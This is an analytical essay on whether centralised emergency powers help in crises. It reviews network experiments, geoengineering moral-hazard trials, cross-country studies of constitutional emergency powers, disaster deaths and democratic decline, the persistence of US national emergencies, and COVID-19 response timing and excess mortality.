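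Most of these groups kept one structure throughout, whereas a government that declares an emergency changes structure in the middle of its work. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* (2011) concerns teams that made such a change. Teams that moved from dispersed to central decision-making became less adaptable without becoming more efficient. Moving in the opposite direction was easier. The first result is a warning about improvised centralisation, because teams that adopt central control suddenly do not get the benefits it may bring to teams accustomed to it. The second is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that people can return to dispersed decisions without great difficulty after an emergency. But governments may find the return harder than laboratory teams do, because they may have laws to repeal and leaders who want to stay in power.

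### How quickly ideas should spread

Another group of studies varies how fast information travels, without putting anyone in charge. These studies address the previous section's argument for dispersal, that regions learn from one another when they try different things.

The usual starting point is *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007), which simulates a hundred agents looking for the best combination of on/off settings. The value of one setting depends on others, so an agent can get stuck on a combination that no single change improves, even though a far better one exists. In each round, an agent may copy a neighbour's better solution or try changing one of its own settings.

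A group looking for the best solution is like hikers in fog looking for the highest hill. A hiker 60 metres up the highest hill hears that a friend has reached 70 metres on a lower one, and moves there. The hiker is now higher, but nobody is climbing the highest hill. In a well-connected group this happens quickly, so the average height rises fast and then stops. News spreads more slowly in a poorly connected group, such as a long line in which each hiker can speak only to the next, so the hikers search more hills properly. This is why well-connected groups in Lazer and Friedman's study did better at first and worse in the long run.

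Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this idea on people in 256 online experiments. Groups of 16 drilled for imaginary oil on a map over 15 rounds, and players could see where their neighbours had drilled and how much they had earned. Every player had exactly three neighbours, but the average path between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links across the eight networks compared (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*). The groups with shorter paths earned more, even though the researchers had designed the maps to reward wide exploration.

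| | Lazer and Friedman | Mason and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 simulated agents | 16 people |
| Exploring | Change one setting at random | Drill anywhere on the map |
| Copying | Copy any better neighbour exactly | Copy as much or as little as one likes |
| Better-connected groups | Ahead early, behind later | Higher earnings over the game |

Differences in how people copy most likely explain the disagreement. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts's players copied one another only partly and inexactly, so a good find attracted attention but players kept searching elsewhere. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in one simulation by changing only the rule for copying. Slow networks performed better when agents copied whichever contact had the highest score, while fast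 networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts.

An experiment with people supports this explanation. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, participants in 16 data-science competitions could improve their own statistical model only in small steps, but could replace it at once with someone else's if that model was better. These rules are close to Lazer and Friedman's, and in every competition, participants in networks that spread information more slowly found better solutions. So people do not always keep enough variety on their own. They did in Mason and Watts's game because its rules let them search freely.

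Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, ran Lazer and Friedman's simulation at 20 levels of difficulty and recorded how often at least one agent found the best solution. A line of agents beat a fully connected group only on moderately difficult problems. On easy problems both groups succeeded, and on very hard ones a neighbour's progress gave little guidance about where to look. Mason and Watts found no significant difference between networks in the chance of finding the best spot, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the maps may have been too easy or too hard for the network to affect it. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest, because average earnings, unlike the chance of finding the best spot, reward finding a good spot early.

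Starting points may matter more than the network. He and colleagues repeated the oil game with groups of 16 AI agents. By default, the agents tended to begin near the centre of the map, and shorter paths in the network brought no significant gain. Shorter paths did help when one added sentence told the agents to choose their first point at random. That sentence also raised earnings by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. When members share the same first guess, faster communication mostly spreads information they already have.

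These results do not show that good communication is harmful in itself. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), a model of collective problem solving, distinguishes copying a solution from working together on a new one. In its simulations, the damage came from copying too early. Groups that collaborated first and copied later found better solutions, shared them widely, and did best in a fully connected network.

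A national order is more like exact copying than like the oil game, in which players could ignore a neighbour's success and drill somewhere else. The argument for dispersal is therefore strongest when nobody yet knows which response works and one region's experiment does little harm to its neighbours. Governments could also centralise the exchange of information but let regions choose their own responses, which would spread information quickly without forcing regions to copy one another.

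### Firms in the Great Recession

Laboratory groups play for small stakes, so it helps to check their results against organisations with more to lose. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, compared firms before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They set out two opposing views. The centralist view is that bad times require painful decisions, such as closing a plant, that only headquarters will make. The localist view is that conditions change so quickly in bad times that the managers on the spot know best.

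The study used interviews with plant managers in ten rich countries and a large official survey of American plants. The interviews measured how much a plant manager could decide without headquarters, for example whether to hire a worker or launch a product. In the industries that the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more beforehand outperformed more centralised ones. The pattern was similar in more turbulent industries, judged by how often products changed and how much share prices moved.

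Aghion and colleagues measured delegation before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. They also tested several alternative explanations, but firms did not adopt their structures at random, and those that trust their plant managers may have better managers. A recession unfolds over months, so it belongs with the slow threats of the worked example, for which dispersed decisions already looked better. A plant that misjudges its market also mainly hurts its own firm, unlike a region that misjudges an epidemic. The study is good evidence against the idea that every crisis requires central control, but weak evidence about crises that spread in days.

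### Does the prospect of protection reduce effort?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Many climate researchers worry that the mere prospect of it will make people less willing to cut emissions, which makes it a convenient test of moral hazard.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested whether learning about this technology makes people do less to cut emissions. They told some of their more than 650 participants in Germany about aerosol injection, then let participants spend real money on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Real spending is better evidence than a survey answer, since people can say they care about the climate without giving anything up. Those who had learned about the technology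 bought more offsets than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw it as a threat and that hearing about it therefore made climate change seem more alarming.

In a larger American trial, reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 people a text on solar geoengineering, on climate change in general or on an unrelated subject, then measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions. A null result can simply mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also tested whether the data ruled out an effect large enough to matter, and concluded that they did.

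Results differed for carbon dioxide removal, a less frightening kind of protection. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 American adults, some of whom read about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Reading about any of several of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. This is risk compensation as defined in the introduction. The evidence that feeling less threatened reduced support is weaker than the evidence that reading made people feel less threatened, because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not the feelings of threat. People who worry less about the climate may oppose emission cuts for other reasons.

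These results would be consistent if the effect of promised protection depends on whether it reassures people. A machine that cleans the air sounds more like a solution than spraying the sky, which sounds desperate. If so, the German and American trials provide little evidence about the rescues that matter most for emergency powers, such as an army that always arrives with sandbags. People know and trust that kind of help, so one would expect it to make them less careful.

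The expectation of moral hazard can affect policy even when no moral hazard occurs. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, which could not prevent the disaster alone. The others, the citizens, decided how much of their money to contribute to ordinary prevention. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and so held back from using it, which left their groups worse off.

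This finding weakens a common argument against emergency help. A health ministry might refuse to stockpile a treatment for fear that hospitals would then neglect hygiene. If the hospitals would have kept up their hygiene anyway, the refusal causes needless deaths. However, the players were ordinary participants with only the rules of a game to guide them, and a ministry that has watched hospitals for decades may predict their behaviour better.

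### From small groups to governments

Size alone makes it risky to generalise from the wheel to a national government. Leavitt showed that a group of *n* people needs at least 2(*n* − 1) messages to solve the symbol problem. In a wheel, all of them go to or from the person in the centre, who must handle at least 8 messages in a group of five but 1,998 in a group of a thousand, which would overwhelm them. Leavitt doubted that the relation between centrality and behaviour would hold in larger groups. Governments cope by adding layers of officials who summarise reports for the people above them, and each layer can delay or distort them. A national crisis centre may therefore lose some of the wheel's speed and accuracy.

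People in these experiments also agree on the goal, which in Leavitt's groups was to find the common symbol, and nobody had to decide whose business should close. In a real emergency, a central authority also settles conflicts of interest. This may be its greatest advantage over dispersed bodies, and also its greatest danger when it ignores the losers. Citizens who feel shut out for two years can stop cooperating, whereas the students at the edge of the wheel only had to put up with a dull job for an hour.

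The experiments provide the least evidence about later preparedness. To test it, researchers could randomly centralise some groups for one problem, return them to the same dispersed structure as the rest, and then give every group an unfamiliar second problem. If the formerly centralised groups did worse, central control would have caused the harm. The study of teams that changed structure comes closest, but it measures how teams cope with the change, not whether an hour of central control leaves them less able to handle a new kind of shock.

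The geoengineering trials also leave long-term effects untested. Participants read about a technology that nobody had yet deployed at scale, and the researchers measured their behaviour soon afterwards. The expectations a town forms over several real rescues could affect behaviour more than a page of text does. Field studies of banks, floods and fires are better suited to testing this because they observe people who have already received help or have a guarantee of it.

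## Emergency powers across countries: deaths, rights and duration

About 70 per cent of countries had constitutional rules on emergencies at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 per cent had them by 2000, as Voigt reports in *Contracting for Catastrophe*. The rules differ widely, so researchers can compare how countries with strong and weak emergency powers fare in disasters.

### An index of emergency powers

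Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of natural disasters is the most direct test of whether strong emergency powers save lives. It uses up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation is one country in one year, and a disaster counts only if it affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants. Bjørnskov and Voigt chose natural disasters because governments do not cause them, whereas a leader can provoke a riot to justify an emergency.

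They scored each constitution on six features, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that suit the executive. Three features concern how easy it is to declare an emergency:

- who may declare it
- who else has to approve
- which events justify it

The other three concern what the executive gains afterwards:

- the power to dissolve parliament
- the power to suspend basic rights
- the power to seize property and censor the media

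Averaging each set of three gives an "ease" score and a "gain" score. A constitution that lets a president declare an emergency alone and for almost any reason, but gain little by it, would score high on ease and low on gain. Bjørnskov and Voigt's later book, *State of Emergency* (2024), uses a similar index and also sorts the world's emergency constitutions into six types.

To relate the scores to deaths, the study estimates this equation:

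ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ(index) + δX + υD + ε

In this equation, the number of people a disaster kills depends on how many people it affects, the two index scores, and other factors grouped as X and D. X stands for measured differences between countries, such as population, income, trade, public spending and type of government. D stands for the year, the region and the legal tradition, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Bjørnskov and Voigt also include the previous year's deaths, because some disasters continue into the next year and some countries are prone to disasters. The main coefficient of interest is γ for the gain score, which should be negative if strong powers save lives.

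### More power, more deaths

The coefficient γ was positive, meaning that at a given number of people affected, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. Because the equation uses logarithms, a γ of 0.807 means that deaths were about 2.2 times (e^0.807) as high at the highest possible gain score as at the lowest.

| Type of disaster | γ for the gain score | Deaths multiplied by |
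|---|---|---|
| All | 0.807 | 2.2 |
| Biological (epidemics) | 0.619 | 1.9 |
| Geophysical (earthquakes, volcanoes) | 1.036 | 2.8 |
| Hydrological (floods) | 1.259 | 3.5 |
| Climatic | 0.652 | 1.9 |

Few countries differ by the full length of the scale. A more typical difference, one standard deviation, is associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error compatible with anything from 25 per cent more deaths to four times as many across the full scale.

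The ease score had no clear association with deaths overall, although more people died in earthquakes and floods where emergencies were easier to declare. When Bjørnskov and Voigt tested the six features one at a time, the power to suspend rights was most strongly associated with deaths. About 68 per cent more people died where the constitution granted it in full. The powers to dissolve parliament, seize property and censor the media were also associated with more deaths, but not reliably. This is modest evidence that suspending rights causes the harm, because constitutions that grant one of these powers often grant others, and it is hard to distinguish their effects by testing each one separately.

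### Misuse, weak states or worse disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt blame the use of disasters as a pretext, and add that giving the executive wide discretion may hamper private relief. For example, a ban on gatherings could stop neighbours from organising a soup kitchen.

Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. Countries where the executive gained more had more internal conflict, and their regulation and public spending grew more after large disasters. But an honest government would also spend more after a large disaster. The evidence that rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare is weaker than the study's summary suggests, because the estimates for both rights measures are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The finding that presidential democracies save more lives than parliamentary ones is also fragile, because the difference almost disappears in the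 full sample.

A rival explanation is that weakly governed states write stronger emergency powers. Generals who rule a country on and off for decades might put sweeping powers into its constitution while neglecting hospitals and letting builders ignore the safety code. An earthquake there would kill many people even if nobody used the powers.

The statistical method does not rule this out. Constitutions seldom change, so the study relies mostly on differences between countries rather than changes within them. Its equation accounts for 79 per cent of the variation between countries' averages but only 4 per cent of the variation within countries over time. It uses a random effects model, which assumes that a country's unmeasured traits, such as the honesty of its building inspectors, are unrelated to its constitution. That assumption is doubtful here. The association grows stronger when the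 study leaves out rich OECD members, so it is not just a contrast between rich and poor countries. The controls for income and type of government also help, but two equally poor countries can still have very different civil services.

The number of people affected is also a weak measure of a disaster's severity. In the equation, a disaster that affects ten times as many people kills only about 21 per cent more. Two disasters that affect the same number of people may not be equally dangerous, since a drought can affect millions and kill few, whereas an earthquake can flatten a single town. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether countries with more people affected by disasters had written stronger powers, and found almost no relation. This eases the concern that countries with more frequent disasters wrote stronger powers, but the check uses the same measure, so it provides little evidence about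 whether countries with deadlier disasters did.

Governments declared an emergency in 23 per cent of the observations, and the association between powers and deaths was not clearly stronger in those years. This is the hardest result to reconcile with misuse, because if the extra powers cause deaths, they should do so mainly when a government has activated them. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that a government may behave as if it were in an emergency without declaring one. Evidence from the pandemic gives this some support. In *This time is different?* (2021) they found that governments used executive decrees as a substitute for declarations, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. They also note that their estimate of the effect of declaring an emergency is imprecise, which may mean that some governments used their powers well and others abused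 them. Still, if the association is the same whether or not a government invokes the powers, they may simply be a marker of badly run states.

The same two researchers found a similar pattern for terrorism. After an attack, countries under a state of emergency were more likely to be attacked again. The selection problem is even clearer here, because governments declare emergencies when they expect more attacks.

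These studies give reason to doubt that strong emergency powers save many lives in ordinary disasters. If the powers did, the bias from weak states or deadlier disasters would have to be large enough to make a real benefit look like a harm. That is possible but not the simplest explanation. The studies do not establish that the powers cause deaths. They also compare legal powers and do not measure how quickly governments act, so a country could have issued its first orders sooner and still lost more lives.

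### Emergencies and democratic decline

Disaster deaths reflect the acute response. To study longer-term effects, researchers have examined whether democracies decline after emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75 per cent.

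These are relative risks. If 20 in every 1,000 democracies would begin to decline in a year without an emergency, the 2019 estimate implies that about 32 would in a year with one, and the 2020 estimate implies 35. Under either estimate, most democracies in a state of emergency would not begin to decline.

Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase reflects changes in how the researchers handled the data. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a summary of the first edition, reports 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down, based on ratings by more than 3,000 country experts. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful or changing a control variable could shift the result noticeably. "Somewhat more than 50 percent more likely" is therefore a safer summary than either figure.

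The larger number is as vulnerable to the selection problem as the smaller one. Lührmann and Rooney accounted for economic development and inequality, but two other explanations remain. An attempted coup may both weaken a democracy and prompt an emergency, or a leader who already intends to stay in power may declare an emergency as a convenient step toward doing so. The first edition's title allowed for this, and its summary described emergencies as a possible symptom of an ill democracy as well as something that may speed its decay. The second edition's summary puts more emphasis on emergencies as a tool for evading democratic limits. If emergencies were only a symptom, restricting them would do little to save a democracy whose leader was determined to end it.

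Later work partly separates these explanations. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared types of emergency in consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but emergencies declared over man-made domestic events were. If declaring an emergency were harmful in itself, emergencies declared over natural disasters should have been associated with decline too. Either the political conflict behind the emergency causes much of the harm, or leaders can abuse an emergency more easily when they have an enemy to blame.

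This seems to conflict with Bjørnskov and Voigt's view that governments misuse natural disasters, but the samples differ. Peltz studied established democracies, whereas Bjørnskov and Voigt included dictatorships and many fragile states. Both could be right if disasters tempt governments everywhere to abuse their powers, but only some countries have courts that can stop them. Peltz did find that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, opposition parties could investigate the government, and the emergency rules were well designed. Countries with good courts also have other strengths, which may explain part of this result.

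The difference between natural and man-made emergencies matters a good deal for technology risks. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory spreads like a natural epidemic, but people will look for someone to blame. A deliberate release would look much more like the political emergencies that Peltz found dangerous.

Case histories show how an emergency can speed up a democratic decline that has already begun. In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, written for the Israel Democracy Institute, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In Turkey, the ruling party had tightened its hold on the media and the courts well before the failed coup of 2016. According to Lührmann and Rooney's summary, the government then used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Turkey replaced its parliamentary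 system with a presidential one while the emergency restricted political activity. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution let the president keep governing by decree.

Hungary, by contrast, had successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015, over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study. These emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. Governments in the five countries also used ordinary laws that worked like emergency powers, and language that made routine measures sound urgent.

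The institute chose these five countries because all of them had suffered a serious decline. They can illustrate how emergencies contribute to decline, but not how often this happens. The institute says that emergencies do not inevitably lead to decline and that many democracies have come through them intact.

### Higgs's ratchet and the American record

The best-known account of why emergency powers last is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, which traces the growth of American government through two world wars and the Depression. Higgs argues that government expands in a crisis because people demand action, then shrinks afterward but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and firms that gained from the expansion defend it, and courts that approved new powers cannot easily reverse those rulings. The public also grows used to a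 larger state, and Higgs gave particular weight to this change in what people think a government may properly do.

To demonstrate a ratchet, a historian has to compare the government's size after a war with "the size it would otherwise have had", because a government that was already growing by 2 per cent a year would be larger after a four-year war anyway. That requires estimating the government's growth trend before the war, and any such estimate is open to dispute.

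The duration of emergency declarations is easier to check, and the United States keeps unusually good records. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to control their use. Every declaration has a sunset clause, so it lapses after one year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it sooner.

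The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had issued or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, which is close to the 48 active emergencies in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The 47 were of these ages:

| Age in June 2026 | Emergencies in force |
|---|---|
| Over 20 years | 12 |
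| 10 to 20 years | 12 |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 |
| 1 to 5 years | 10 |
| Under 1 year | 3 |

Half of them were more than 11 years old. The table leaves out six recent orders, including three on tariffs, for which the list shows neither a renewal nor an end. The total has also been rising. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in force in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*).

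The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the latest renewal by stating that relations have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981.

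President Trump also renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the twenty-fifth year in a row. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the financial sanctions that President Bush introduced under a companion order in September 2001. She wrote that nobody decided the sanctions should last forever, but letting them lapse was unthinkable, so they "became permanent anyway." She added that later presidents applied them to Venezuela and fentanyl, which nobody had in mind in 2001.

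The sunset clause failed because a president can renew an emergency with just a signature, and one who lets it lapse may be blamed for the next attack. Congress is a weak check because the president can veto its vote to end an emergency. President Trump vetoed such a vote in 2019 to keep his emergency at the Mexican border, and Congress could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to override him, as Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* notes. A sunset clause would work better if renewal required a vote in Congress, because the power would then end if Congress did nothing.

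The American record supports part of Higgs's argument, that emergency powers outlast the crises that prompted them, but less power has accumulated than the number of emergencies suggests. Most of the 47 emergencies impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. Congress would probably have passed some of these sanctions as ordinary law without the emergencies, and they might have lasted just as long. A freeze on Sudanese assets also does little to weaken an American city's preparations for an epidemic. The emergencies more plausibly harm Congress, which gets less practice in deciding such questions because presidents can decide them alone.

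### Powers that governments gave back

At least 34 of the 91 American emergency declarations on the Brennan Center's list have formally ended, although presidents merged several of these into new ones. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush suspended a law on wages for federal construction work and restored it within two months. The emergency over apartheid in South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years.

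Countries have also reversed whole systems of emergency power. Austria abandoned its emergency constitution after the Second World War, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. During India's emergency in the mid-1970s, Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to limit the courts' review of emergency declarations, and India later undid the amendment. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some security forces hesitated, so the attempt collapsed overnight, and Yoon later lost office.

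Even so, a government that gives up emergency powers can take them back just as easily. President Biden ended the emergency at the Mexican border on his first day in office in January 2021, but the statutes behind it stayed in force. President Trump declared an emergency there again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

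## COVID-19: speed of response and deaths

COVID-19 makes governments easier to compare than earthquakes or floods do, because nearly all of them faced the same virus within about three months in early 2020. Researchers also recorded the dates of government orders, so they can compare speed as well as deaths. Most of this work compares democracies with autocracies, on the theory that autocrats face fewer checks. This is only a rough substitute for comparing emergency powers, because a democracy can give its prime minister sweeping authority for a few months.

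### Which governments acted first

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined how far the virus had spread by the time governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. They found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, with the most solid democracies particularly slow, and concluded that entrenched rights are hard to override. But many democracies took the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death was severe enough. Democracies also differed a great deal from one another, for reasons the study could not identify.

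*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers the OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Here too, stronger democracies acted later. About 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their outbreaks, hospitals and age structures differed widely. Governments tended to follow nearby countries, and strong democracies did so most.

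This copying weakens one argument for deferring to the executive, which is that it knows more than anyone else about the danger. A government that closes schools because the country next door has done so is not using special knowledge of its own outbreak. Copying can still be sensible, since a neighbour's full hospitals are a warning. Neighbours also infect each other, so some apparent copying may be governments responding to the same danger.

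A later and larger study of 188 countries, *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Wehner and Hallerberg, 2025), found instead that democracies locked down faster than autocracies. Leaders' personal traits mattered little, although countries with a doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down, perhaps because having a doctor in the post helped hesitant leaders justify waiting.

Other studies also disagree on whether democracies responded more slowly. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, followed 173 countries until October 2021 and found that democracies responded more slowly and with milder measures. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) found that democracy did not predict the speed of response in 152 countries. *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19* found that political rights and civil liberties could not explain when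 countries locked down.

| Study | Countries | What it timed | Result for democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheibub and colleagues | Democracies and autocracies | Stage of spread at which four measures began | Slower |
| Sebhatu and colleagues | OECD members | Nationwide adoption of five measures | Stronger ones slower |
| Redlin | 173 | Lockdown measures up to October 2021 | Slower and milder |
| Chen and colleagues | 152 | How quickly overall strictness rose | No clear difference |
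| Wehner and Hallerberg | 188 | Lockdowns at the start of the pandemic | Faster |

Some of these results are compatible because the samples differ. The OECD has hardly any autocracies, so Sebhatu and colleagues mainly compared strong democracies with weaker ones. Democracies could respond faster than autocracies worldwide even if the strongest democracies respond more slowly than weaker ones.

The studies also timed different things, so a government that banned concerts early but never ordered a lockdown can count as fast in one study and slow in another. Sebhatu and colleagues counted a policy only once it applied to the whole country. This makes a federation look late if its worst-hit states closed their schools before the others did, even if those states acted at the right time.

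Wealth complicates the comparison further, because autocracies are poorer on average. *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19* found that countries with weak sanitation and health systems locked down as fast as they could, but Redlin found that richer countries responded more quickly, though more mildly. Adjusting for wealth could therefore make democracies look faster or slower, depending on how a study measures wealth and speed.

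### When to start the clock

The choice of starting date can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the dates. Italy and Spain are a good example. Angelici, Berta and colleagues, in *Divided We Survive?*, date Italy's first case to 20 February 2020 and its national lockdown to about 11 March. Spain detected its first case on 31 January and locked down on 14 March. The study also matches the two epidemics by the day on which each country had the same number of hospital patients, which was 25 February in Italy and 7 March in Spain. These dates give three answers to the question of which country locked down faster:

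| Clock starts on | Days to lockdown, Italy | Days to lockdown, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 70 | 73 |
| The first case | 20 | 43 |
| The day of equal hospital numbers | 15 | 7 |

Italy locked down slightly earlier than Spain and much sooner after its first case, but Spain locked down at an earlier stage of its epidemic. Italy's response time also depends on which case and which order are counted. Counting from the infections confirmed in two Chinese tourists at the end of January would double it to about 40 days. Counting from the February case to the first binding order on any town would reduce it to about three days, because the government sealed off two small outbreaks around 23 February.

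The stage of the epidemic is the best starting point for judging whether a government acted in time, since a lockdown on a given date does more good where fewer people are already infected. But the stage is hard to measure. If researchers judge it by confirmed cases, a country that tests few people will appear to have acted early. Many autocracies tested little, so case counts would tend to make them look faster than they were. Hospital numbers depend less on testing, but they reflect infections from a week or more earlier.

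### Early lockdowns by repressive governments

Some governments may also have acted early for reasons unrelated to health. *Windows of repression* (Barceló, Kubinec and colleagues, 2022) examines whether states used pandemic policies against dissidents. It found that repressive states locked down earlier and for longer than more liberal ones, according to a notice from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, *Repressive governments restricted citizens’ freedoms for longer under the guise of COVID-19*.

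A ban on gatherings stops protests as well as infections, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. If repressive governments had mainly been quicker to see the danger, they would probably have locked down earlier, but not necessarily kept restrictions for longer. Their longer restrictions make political motives more plausible but do not prove them, because a state with poor hospitals also has reason to delay reopening.

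This finding need not contradict Wehner and Hallerberg's, because repression and autocracy only partly overlap. Some elected governments abuse their citizens, and some autocracies use little open violence. Together, the studies do not support the general claim that governments with fewer checks respond faster. They also show that an early order is poor evidence that a government cares about public health.

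### Reported deaths and excess deaths

At first glance, autocracies appear to have had lower death rates from COVID-19. Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, compared deaths reported by 12 December 2020 with two measures of democracy. More democratic countries reported more deaths per million, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.48 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

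However, a country's reported deaths depend on whether it tests the dying, how doctors fill in death certificates and whether officials publish the results. Annaka therefore added a transparency index based on how much economic and social data a government had disclosed to the World Bank in earlier years. Transparency had a correlation of 0.65 with reported deaths, stronger than democracy's. Across 108 countries, democracy no longer had a clear association with reported deaths once the analysis adjusted for transparency, age, income and other factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of transparency was associated with about 36 per cent more reported deaths.

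Annaka takes this as a sign that autocracies manipulated their data. That is plausible, but the analysis also adjusts for confirmed cases per million. A government that saves lives by preventing infections will have fewer cases, so the adjustment removes the benefit of prevention from the comparison. This makes the analysis closer to a comparison of deaths among people already known to be infected. The result is good evidence that reported deaths are unreliable, but weaker evidence that autocracies had no advantage in containing the virus.

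Excess mortality avoids the most obvious of these problems because it counts deaths regardless of the cause on the certificate. It also includes people who died because hospitals were full. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) compared excess mortality in 80 countries in 2020, before most people could get a vaccine. It found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries, after adjusting for income, age, health spending, weight, temperature and globalisation. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million, about a quarter of the average of 923.

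The direction of the association therefore depends on which deaths are counted:

| Study | Deaths counted | Association with democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Annaka, before adjustment | Reported | More deaths |
| Annaka, after adjustment | Reported | No clear association |
| Martín-Martín and colleagues | Excess | Fewer deaths |

Part of this difference comes from the choice of countries. Only states with good death registers can supply excess mortality figures, and only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian. The result is therefore mostly a comparison between better and worse democracies. It is weak evidence about China, or about dozens of poor autocracies that do not count their dead reliably.

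Excess mortality also includes deaths unrelated to the virus. Armenia had the highest figure in the sample, at 3,377 per million, but it fought a war with Azerbaijan that autumn. The expected number of deaths is itself an estimate. Martín-Martín and colleagues used the average of earlier years, which is too low for a country with an ageing population, so some ordinary deaths there count as excess.

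Even with these flaws, excess mortality is the better measure for comparing countries. The likely bias from concealment also strengthens the result, since an autocracy that hides deaths from its registers will look safer than it was. Martín-Martín and colleagues cite an estimate by Cassan and van Steenvoort that the world would have reported about 400,000 more deaths in the pandemic's first year, or 13 per cent more, if every country had been fully democratic. These additional deaths are ones that occurred but went unreported.

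The study also divides democracy into five parts. Political culture, which includes public support for democratic government, had the strongest association, with 327 fewer deaths per million for each point. Well-functioning government came next, at 203 fewer, then civil liberties, at 149. A shared belief that the government is legitimate may lead people to isolate when ill without being forced to. That belief takes decades to build, so the association may reflect long-standing qualities of a society more than its leaders' decisions in 2020.

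### Whether abuses saved lives

Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, studied what governments did rather than what kind of regime they had. They recorded violations of democratic standards in 144 countries from March to December 2020. A lockdown or school closure did not count by itself, because international human rights law lets governments restrict movement and assembly in a genuine emergency. The researchers looked for seven kinds of abuse:

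- discrimination
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture
- violent enforcement
- emergency measures without a time limit
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation about the virus
- restrictions on the media

Kenyan police killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews, according to Amnesty International, and authorities in the Philippines locked people in dog cages. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between such violations and reported COVID-19 deaths.

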